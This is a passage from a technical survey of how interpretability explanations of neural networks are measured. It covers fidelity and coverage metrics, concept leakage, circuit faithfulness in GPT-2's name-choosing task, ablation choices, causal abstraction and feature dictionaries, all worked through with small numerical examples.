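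This explains the four-feature example well, since every number there is correct and the measures only assess different things. It explains some of the other failures less well. Stating the purpose more clearly would not help a network that fails because it was never trained on grey patches, or stop blurred maps from scoring better. Those are faults in the measurement, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the value that replaces a removed feature, can be either a measurement fault or a difference in purpose.

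All eight measures also use only the model's outputs, so, like output agreement, they can't distinguish networks that compute the same scores differently. Shanklin and colleagues mention a stricter view, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. No test that changes only the input can establish that.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, and a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

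Nair and co-authors, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure based on Shapley values. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then divides the difference between an applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

The first open choice is the reference applicant. Nair and co-authors illustrate with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone who only just qualified. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, which shows her where she fell short of approval. In a comparison with a very strong applicant, a factor could look like a serious weakness even though many approved borrowers share it.

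The second choice is how to treat factors that act together, and the setting does not clearly determine it. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice that gives two reasons lists missed payments and recent inquiries.

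| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, missed payments | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, heavy use of credit | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice chosen using Shapley values also scores best on the sufficiency gap. The notice that scores best on comprehensiveness names missed payments and one of the two interacting factors, because correcting either interacting factor removes their whole joint effect.

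If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting any other entry except her credit history. But the notice based on Shapley values gives her no reason to check it. Since one purpose of the law is to help applicants find errors and improve their applications, Shanklin and colleagues count this against the procedure.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss factors that matter, so they don't propose it. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one changes nothing, so the rule would give neither factor any weight. The applicant would have to correct both to remove the penalty, so a useful notice would have to name both.

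## Coverage: how much of the model an explanation accounts for

An explanation fails on coverage when it leaves out a reason the reader needs to know, even if every reason it gives is true. The refusal notice based on Shapley values failed in this way when it omitted the applicant's use of credit. A figure such as "90% coverage" means little until the reader knows what the 90% is a share of, and researchers use at least four different totals.

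### Inputs, outputs, features and activity

Coverage may be a share of the inputs to which an explanation could apply. Anchors, a method by Ribeiro and co-authors, explains one decision with a short list of conditions that are enough to produce it. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example where the conditions are that certain regions of a photograph are present. When they are, the model answers "pickup" whatever happens to the other regions. In symbols, f(z) = f(x) for every input z that meets the conditions, where f is the model and x is the original input.

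The guarantee is rarely perfect, so researchers report two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs that meet the conditions, and precision is the share of those inputs on which the model gives the same answer. Here are three possible explanations of why the invented classifier, with its score L + 3T, reports disease on an X-ray with both a lesion and a tag.

| Conditions | Coverage | Precision |
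|---|---|---|
| lesion | 50% | 95% |
| tag | 50% | 100% |
| lesion and tag | 47.5% | 100% |

The last explanation has perfect precision, even though the lesion makes no difference when the tag is present. The only sign that one condition is unnecessary is the explanation's slightly lower coverage. A researcher who accepts 95% precision would also accept "lesion" alone, although the lesion never decides the diagnosis.

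For a rule list, Dembinsky and colleagues describe "input coverage" as the share of inputs that at least one rule captures, and "output coverage" as the share of possible answers that appear in the rules. A rule list can easily score 100% on both. The loan rules end with "otherwise approve", so they capture every applicant and include both answers, whatever the lender's network uses.

A researcher can also measure coverage as a share of the model's output. They can count the decisions that an explanation reproduces (output agreement) or measure how much of the variation in a numerical score the explanation accounts for.

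A third way to measure coverage is by the share of the model's features that an explanation names. If the X-ray classifier uses the lesion and the hospital tag, an explanation that mentions only the lesion names one feature out of two. A doctor or regulator would probably most like to know this share, but calculating it for a trained network requires a full list of the features the network uses. The count also depends on how finely people divide features, since a hospital tag could be one feature or several letters and a border.

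The fourth is the network's internal activity. Feature dictionaries, for example, leave an error term, the part of the activity they fail to reconstruct.

### The same explanation on different inputs

These shares can differ greatly for the same explanation, and most of them depend on which inputs the researcher uses. One example is the share of the X-ray score's variance (its average squared distance from the mean) that the lesion accounts for.

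1. In the data, 95% of images with a lesion also have a tag, so their average score is 1 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.85. Images without a lesion average 3 × 0.05 = 0.15.
2. The best prediction from the lesion alone is therefore 3.85 for half the images and 0.15 for the other half. These predictions have a variance of (3.85 − 0.15)² ÷ 4 = 3.42.
3. The actual scores have a variance of 3.85, so the lesion accounts for 3.42 ÷ 3.85, or 89%.

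If the lesion and the tag become independent, the two averages are 2.5 and 1.5, and the predictions have a variance of 0.25. The actual scores have a variance of 2.5, so the lesion's share falls to 10%.

| Measure for the explanation "lesion" | In the data | If lesion and tag are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Images that show a lesion | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions matched by "disease if lesion" | 95% | 50% |
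| Variance in the score accounted for | 89% | 10% |
| Features named | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The tag alone accounts for 98.8% of the variance in the data, so most of the lesion's 89% is variance that the tag also accounts for. Counting the lesion first leaves only 11% for the tag, while counting the tag first leaves about 1% for the lesion. A high share for the expected feature when it is counted first therefore doesn't show that the unexpected feature is minor.

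### A completeness score for concepts

Concept methods often score one concept at a time. A researcher may find ten concepts that each affect the output and still not know whether they are enough to explain it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for the whole set:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the network − chance)

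To measure the first term, the researcher calculates how strongly each concept's direction is present in the internal activity for each input and sets weak values to zero. She then trains a small network to rebuild the activity from those strengths. She feeds the rebuilt activity through the remaining layers of the original network and compares the answers with the correct labels. A score of 0 means that the rebuilt activity gives accuracy no better than guessing, and 1 means that it gives the same accuracy as the original activity.

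Yeh and colleagues use an extreme example to show why a set of features needs its own score. In a version with ten features, each is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, and the model outputs yes if an odd number are present. Someone who knows whether nine of the features are present can only guess the output. An explanation that names only those nine therefore has a completeness of 0 and accounts for none of the model's outputs, even though it names 90% of the features the model uses. An explanation that names all ten has a completeness of 1.

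They also applied the method to a network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so this completeness corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Phrases close to one concept often contained "worst" and "awful", and phrases close to another contained "excellent" and "perfectly".

To check that the network responded to the concepts, Yeh and colleagues added five typical phrases for one concept at a time to the end of each test review. The average score, where higher means more positive, started at 0.516. It fell to 0.103 for the "worst" concept and rose to 0.678 for the "excellent" one. This is evidence of fidelity that completeness alone would not have provided.

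Completeness does not penalise extra concepts, because the small network can ignore them, so a long enough list of arbitrary directions could score close to 1. It also does not penalise concepts that make no sense to people. Yeh and colleagues therefore added a separate term to the training that favours concepts whose typical examples resemble each other. They suggest that high completeness with incoherent concepts may mean that the original network relies on something hard to explain.

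A concept can also score well even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a lesion always means disease, so the X-ray classifier diagnoses 95% of patients correctly. Given only whether there is a lesion, the rebuilding step can produce the activity of an image with both features when there is one, and with neither when there isn't. The classifier's last step then gives the right diagnosis every time.

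The lesion's completeness is (100 − 50) ÷ (95 − 50) = 1.11, while the tag, which determines every diagnosis, scores only 1. The lesion scores higher because the formula compares answers with the correct labels. If it compared them with the classifier's own decisions, the lesion would score 0.9 and the tag 1. The tag would then correctly rank first, but 0.9 is still very high for a feature that never determines the diagnosis.

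### Named attributes first, then the remainder

Completeness is a single number that doesn't describe what an explanation misses. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) split a network's decisions into a part that people's labels can predict and a remainder. They studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and kitchens. To explain its decisions, they used a second set of photographs with labelled objects, and kept the 112 labels common enough to be useful.

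1. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the yes-or-no labels alone. A penalty removes labels that contribute little.
2. Keep that part fixed and add a second linear part, which reads the network's own internal features through only r directions.
3. Choose r large enough for the combined model to match most of the network's answers, but small enough for people to examine the directions.

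The complete explanation gives each possible answer a score:

scores = W·A(x) + V·U·f(x)

Here A(x) is the list of labels for image x, f(x) is the list of internal features, U picks out the r directions, and W and V are weights. The order of the first two steps matters because fitting both parts together would have let the second part copy the network's last layer, making the labels unnecessary.

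Even a linear model given all the internal features didn't match the network perfectly on the new photographs, so Ramaswamy and colleagues used its performance as a ceiling. They grouped the 365 scenes into two broad classes for one test and 16 for another.

| Task | Labels kept | Match from labels alone | Match with eight unnamed directions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 6 | 95.7% | not needed | 97.7% |
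| 16 scene types | 29 | 46.2% | over 75% | 78.0% |

For indoor and outdoor scenes, the six labels were sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling. For the 16 scene types, the average was 46.2%, but results varied widely by type. The labels recovered 99% of the images that the network classified as homes or hotels, but none of those in seven other types, including mountains and indoor sports. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the photographs included more homes than other scenes. A collection with fewer homes might therefore have given a much lower average for the same network. Unlike completeness, the percentages don't subtract chance, so an explanation that always gave the most common answer would still score above zero.

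The unnamed directions may be meaningful. When the researchers allowed four of them, the photographs that most strongly activated one direction showed castle-like buildings. People could add such a concept to the list of labels to reduce the remainder.

As with any surrogate, a good match doesn't establish that the network uses the labels, and ELUDE includes no intervention to test whether it does. Because ELUDE fits the labels first, it attributes to them everything they share with the remainder, just as counting the lesion first left only 11% for the tag. ELUDE can also underestimate what the labels explain, since a linear model can miss combinations of labels that a more complex one would capture.

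A remainder with few directions can still be important, because a single direction is enough to represent a hospital tag. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that people might misuse their method by citing a small remainder to claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable".

### Concept values that contain more than the concept

A concept bottleneck model is a network designed to be fully explainable in terms of named concepts. It first predicts these concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then works out its answer from those predictions alone.

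Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a published bottleneck model that identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes. A linear model given people's labels for the same attributes matched only 29.4% of the bottleneck model's answers, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network trained on the same birds. Adding eight unnamed directions raised the bottleneck model's match to over 80%. The researchers also listed the ten most important attributes for each species according to ELUDE and according to the model's own weights, and the two lists shared only two attributes on average.

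Some of the gap may come from a shortage of data, as the researchers had only about 17 photographs per species to fit the linear model. They also point to the bottleneck's use of continuous numbers for concept values as a cause. The model became much less accurate when its creators converted these values to yes-or-no answers, so the exact values seem to contain information that the concepts' names don't convey.

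This is called leakage. Suppose an X-ray model reports the probability of a lesion and then makes its diagnosis from that number alone.

| Lesion | Tag | Reported probability of a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model detects lesions with perfect accuracy. But the value also encodes whether there is a tag, and a flexible enough last step can compute the diagnosis from the tag alone. A doctor would see only "lesion: 0.8" followed by "no disease".

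*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's value for it, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the model's value for one concept carries extra information about other concepts.

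These definitions miss some cases where a value contains information it shouldn't. The values in the example above reveal the tag, but if a lesion always means disease, there is no task leakage, because the true concept already determines the label. If the lesion is the only concept, there is no inter-concept leakage either.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores both kinds of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes a related approach, comparing two simple classifiers that predict the label. One receives the true concepts and the other receives the model's values for them, starting with the concepts least correlated with the label. If the classifier using the model's values does better, those values must contain information about the label that the true concepts don't.

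A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck had a task-leakage score of 0.052, and the leakiest type scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept values had almost no leakage because the rest of the model did not depend on them, so an explanation based on them would not account for the model's answer.

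One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the last step, as in models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). In the X-ray example, rounding turns both 0.9 and 0.8 into 1, which hides the tag. But rounding wouldn't help if the model had learned to detect the tag and classify it as a lesion, which would be right for 95% of images. Performance may also fall substantially when the last step has to rely on the concepts alone, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes.

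### Longer explanations and readable ones

An explanation can usually account for more of a model if it is longer or more complicated. Suppose a network's score is a sum of 1,000 independent features, and their contributions to its variance are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. The 16 largest features account for 45% of the variance, but it takes about 470 to reach 90%, which is more than anyone can keep in mind.

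In a later paper, *UFO* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured a related trade-off. They limited explanations of scene classifiers to 16 concepts, citing evidence that people can reason with only about 16 or 32. They expressed the concepts as yes or no, as probabilities, or as unrestricted numbers, in order from easiest to hardest to read. The table gives the average distance between the explanation's scores and the network's, so lower is better.

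| How the explanation expresses each concept | Indoor or outdoor | 16 scene types |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 |
| Probability | 6.79 | 2.54 |
| Unrestricted number | 0.93 | 1.26 |

Unrestricted numbers matched the network best on both tasks, which supports the trade-off, although probabilities did worse than yes-or-no values on the simpler task. Some of the unrestricted numbers' advantage over yes-or-no values may be leakage, because they came from the network's own features, while the yes-or-no values came from people's labels. The reader sees 16 names in either case, but the unrestricted numbers can include information from features that aren't on the list.

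Another option is to explain a smaller region of inputs. Adding conditions to an Anchors explanation can make it more precise, but can never increase the number of inputs it applies to. A hospital could collect thousands of short, precise explanations this way and still have none that applies to an unusual patient.

### What an explanation's silence proves

Since readable explanations have to leave things out, it matters what people conclude from an omission. Most of the law students in the bail study who saw rules without race or gender trusted the model, and their reasoning may have been something like this:

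1. The explanation gives the features that the model uses.
2. None of those features is harmful.
3. Therefore, the model uses no harmful feature.

The first premise has two meanings. If it means that the model uses every feature on the list, a faithful explanation can satisfy it, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that the list includes every feature the model uses, the conclusion follows, but somebody has to show that the list is complete.

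An explanation can agree with a model's outputs almost all the time and still omit part of what the model does. Suppose the X-ray classifier also reverses its diagnosis whenever a faint mark appears, which happens on 1 image in 10,000. The explanation "disease if tag" omits the mark and still agrees with the classifier 99.99% of the time. A random test of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of including no marked images, and it takes about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the researcher might see only one disagreement and could easily dismiss it.

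Real explanations fail to match the model far more often, which makes such a feature harder to notice. In the indoor and outdoor test, even the ceiling of 97.7% leaves 230 unmatched answers in every 10,000. A feature that is rare in the data can also become common. If someone can add the mark deliberately, "disease if tag" will be wrong about every image they alter. Zhao similarly warns that, for safety, the smallest adequate explanation of average behaviour may omit something that matters only on rare or adversarial inputs.

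The argument from silence needs stronger premises:

- The features named in the explanation account for the output on every input of interest, including inputs where the harmful feature changes and everything else stays the same.
- Each name means what the reader thinks it means, so a value labelled "lesion" doesn't also contain the tag.
- If the concern is discrimination against a group, no feature on the list acts as a substitute for membership of that group.

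The first premise can allow for small errors if we use a bound like the one for surrogates on shifted inputs. Suppose an explanation uses only the named features, and its score is within ε of the model's on every input in some set. If two of those inputs differ only in an unnamed feature, the explanation gives both the same score, so the model's scores for them differ by at most 2ε.

For the X-ray classifier, without the faint mark, the best explanation that uses only the lesion gives a score of 2.5 when there is a lesion and 1.5 when there isn't. It is wrong by 1.5 on all four kinds of image, so the bound is 3, which equals the effect of the tag.

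If the researcher considers only images with both the lesion and the tag or neither, an explanation based on the lesion can match the score perfectly, with ε = 0. But no two images in that set differ only in the tag, so the result can't show how the tag affects the score.

The bound depends on the largest error in the set, while output agreement, completeness and ELUDE's percentages are averages. Finding the largest error is much harder than computing an average, because a large network has too many possible inputs to test them all. If people already suspect a particular feature, it is usually easier to change that feature and see whether the output changes, but this only works for features they have thought of.

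## Fidelity and coverage inside the network: circuits and feature dictionaries

Networks can reach the same scores in different ways. To tell them apart, researchers change a network's internal activity while it runs, which lets them test claims about particular components, such as the claim that a certain group of attention heads determines the next word. Looking inside also lets them define coverage as a share of a specific total, such as all the attention heads or all the activity at one layer.

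### Patching and ablation

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find the parts responsible, researchers measure the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". They then use activation patching:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
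2. Run it on a similar sentence without the crucial information, such as one with three unrelated names, and record the output of one attention head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace that head's output with the recorded one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the logit differences. A large fall means that the head carried information the network needed.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a finer version called path patching. It replaces only what a head sends along chosen routes, for example directly to the final scores. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

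Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the researcher must choose a replacement. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which can itself disrupt the network because later parts may rely on the component's usual average output. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference sentences. If those sentences all need a name at the end but use different names, the average retains the information that a name comes next but not which name. Resample ablation uses the component's output from another input, as in patching.

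### A circuit that chooses a name

Wang and colleagues used these tools to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. On 100,000 such sentences, the network gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right one.

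Their circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. Its main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others use this to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

They tested these roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that lowered the score of the right name, something no sensible plan for the task would include. They speculated that these heads make the network's predictions less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

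To test the circuit as a whole, they ablated every attention head outside it. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit alone. Their measure of faithfulness is the gap between them:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original difference. But Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place, so this result doesn't show that the 26 heads can do the task alone. When the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer, the network could no longer do the task.

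### Why faithfulness is not enough

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the job. The researchers called these heads "backup name movers" and added eight of them to the circuit. The backups may have developed because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which rewarded robustness to missing parts.

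A circuit can therefore match the model while leaving out parts the model would need if other parts failed. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two identical subcircuits, A and B, either of which can produce the answer alone. Suppose the score is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 otherwise.

| Proposed circuit | Score of the circuit | Score of the model | Circuit with A removed | Model with A removed |
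|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both proposals are perfectly faithful, but only the larger one still behaves like the model after someone removes A. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For every set K of components in the circuit, the following number should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A circuit that contained the entire network would pass easily, so they also required minimality. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which this number is large:

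minimality score = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

In the example, removing part of A from the larger circuit does not change the score while B is working. If K is B, removing that part lowers the score from 3 to 0, so it counts as necessary.

Their circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. For the completeness test, there are too many possible sets K to try them all, so they tried random sets, then whole classes of heads, and finally sets they built one component at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. The circuit looked complete when they used random sets and whole classes. With the last method, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

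A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two negative heads had a smaller faithfulness gap than the full circuit (0.1 versus 0.46), but random removals showed that it was much less complete. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would therefore favor the circuit that omits more of the mechanism.

The account still led to a useful prediction. If the network finds the right name by picking the one that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. After Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the network ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead left the rate at 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result doesn't depend on the ablations they used to find the circuit.

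### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to change a component's whole output, one connection or a whole path
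- what value to insert
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy information or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. For the version that best represents the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when the ablated activity was replaced with activity from another sentence rather than with an average, and also when the ablation covered every token position.

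The score also depends on whether the researcher averages across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. If the researcher calculates a percentage for each sentence first, she gets 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Both calculations hide that the circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence. Miller and colleagues found large variation between sentences in the real circuit too, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and they recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

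Some of these differences are measurement errors, but others arise because the methods test different things. Mean ablation keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit also has to include the parts that make the network produce a name.

Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on how it is ablated. They use a tiny network built by hand, so the whole algorithm is known. The network calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activity with activity from another input therefore changes nothing, which leaves the connection out of the circuit, but setting its activity to zero breaks the network, which puts it in. Three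 automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their results with the correct circuit for zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to ablate connections, then compared all three with the correct circuit for the ablation they used or approximated. All three matched it perfectly.

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on which sentences are used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on one variant of the name task and tested them on others. With one fast method and 5% of GPT-2's connections, the circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary ones, better than the circuit found on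 them. These scores are so low that the method probably failed to find a good circuit at that size, but they still show that one can't tell from a circuit's name, such as "the indirect-object circuit", which sentences it accounts for.

### Comparing the methods for finding circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods under the same conditions. It includes the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its faithfulness score is:

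f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full network.

A method can produce circuits of any size, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They then calculate the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1. A smaller area is better, and values of f above 1 count against a circuit just as values below 1 do. They calculate a separate measure for researchers who want only the components that improve performance.

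| Method | Name task, GPT-2 | Name task, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not practical |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, instead of patching them one by one. The version with integrated gradients repeats the estimate at several points between the two inputs, and was the best method overall. The information flow routes method selects connections where one component's output resembles the next one's input, without any intervention. It did no better than chance on the science questions.

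Patching each connection measures its effect exactly, but this method did badly on Qwen, perhaps partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, since it is slow. It also measures each connection separately, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination, just as ablating one feature at a time can miss redundant inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a competition built on the benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions helped.

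These scores compare outputs, so a good score doesn't prove that a method found the right parts. Mueller and colleagues therefore included a small model they had trained to use a known circuit. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 28% for patching each connection. The benchmark also finds most circuits with the same kind of ablation it uses to score them, and methods that used other ablations did worse. Given Miller and colleagues' findings, their lower scores are partly a result of how the benchmark scores circuits.

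### Matching the network to an algorithm

Identifying a circuit shows where a computation happens, but not necessarily what each part computes. Causal abstraction is a way to test a hypothesis about what the parts compute. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables, matches each variable to part of the network's activity, and checks whether changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching activity affects the network's output.

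For two-digit addition, the variable might be the carry. Mueller and colleagues use the example 17 + 25, where the units add to 12 and the algorithm carries a one. In 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but insert the carry from 30 + 47, it answers 32 instead of 42. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, using the activity she has matched to the carry. If the network also answers 32, the match has passed one test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

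A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and co-authors, rotates the activity and learns which directions to swap so that the network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. Mueller and colleagues compared this method with masks that choose single neurons or entries from a feature dictionary. The table shows the average accuracy across the layers of Llama-3.1. The multiple-choice results are from the easier science questions.

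| What the researcher swaps | Answer letter | Position of the answer | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from alignment search | 88% | 74% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 85% | 69% | 47% |
| Selected dictionary features | 74% | 55% | 38% |

Dictionary features did worse than ordinary neurons on all three variables. This is a fair warning about using public dictionaries to find a variable the researcher already has in mind, but weaker evidence about using them to find variables nobody has thought of. The score for the carried 1 may be low because the search missed it or because Llama doesn't use it. The second explanation is plausible, since other researchers have reported that language models add with trigonometry.

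### The objection that any algorithm fits

Alignment search allows only rotations, a kind of linear map, so it may miss information that some networks store in a more complicated form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that removing all limits on the map makes the test uninformative, because any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity at every layer, that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that produces it, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit.

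Roughly, the reason is that if every input produces its own pattern of activity, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the pattern, work out the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose a pattern that makes the network give that answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm's computation, as the nonlinear probes of the Othello network did part of the computation needed to find a disc's colour.

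Sutter and colleagues tested this on the name task with Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complicated map, the match was perfect even for networks with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, the match improved roughly in step with the network's performance on the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues suggest this might favour linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

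*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that a match of this kind counts as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, because people can use it to control the network. But the match may lack explanatory value. An explanation should help predict what happens on new inputs. For example, a child who has learned a general rule for comparing two shapes or two faces should also be able to compare two arrows. If she can't, the rule was the wrong account of what she had learned.

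Sutter and colleagues' own results provide evidence for this. Their maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training. A map that had found the network's own variable should work for new names if the network does. Mueller and colleagues use new names in the benchmark's private test for the same reason. These tests matter because complicated maps are still attractive. In the 2025 competition, methods with nonlinear parts improved substantially on the earlier results for finding variables.

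Even a linear map can match a network to an algorithm that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in the normal way but has one added neuron. This neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A researcher then tests the false hypothesis that the model uses a plural verb when the subject is a woman.

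Suppose the extra neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and another direction, which does control the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The swap uses a direction halfway between the two:

1. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1).
2. Along the halfway direction, the woman's activity is further on by 4/√2. Moving the man's activity by that amount adds 2 to each number.
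3. The result is (0, 1). The verb direction is now positive, so the network writes "are".

The swap read the gender from a neuron that the network ignores and wrote the change to a direction that it uses, which makes it look as though the network turned "woman" into a plural verb. Sutter and Yao's group call this a parasite feature. They report finding such features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with only slightly more freedom than a rotation allows. They conclude that matching under intervention is necessary for fidelity but not sufficient.

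*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every corresponding intervention, this doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A claim about location, such as "layer 12 stores the carry", also requires matching that variable to a separate block of activity.

### How much activity a dictionary rebuilds

Circuits and causal abstraction both need a task that the researcher has chosen. A feature dictionary instead tries to account for all the activity at some point in a network. The sparse autoencoder that learns it rewrites the activity a as a list of feature strengths z, from which it rebuilds an approximation â. A common training objective is:

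|a − â|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives shorter lists and worse reconstructions. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Two measures of coverage are common. Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the variation in the activity, where ā is the average activity:

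variance explained = 1 − (average of |a − â|²) ÷ (average of |a − ā|²)

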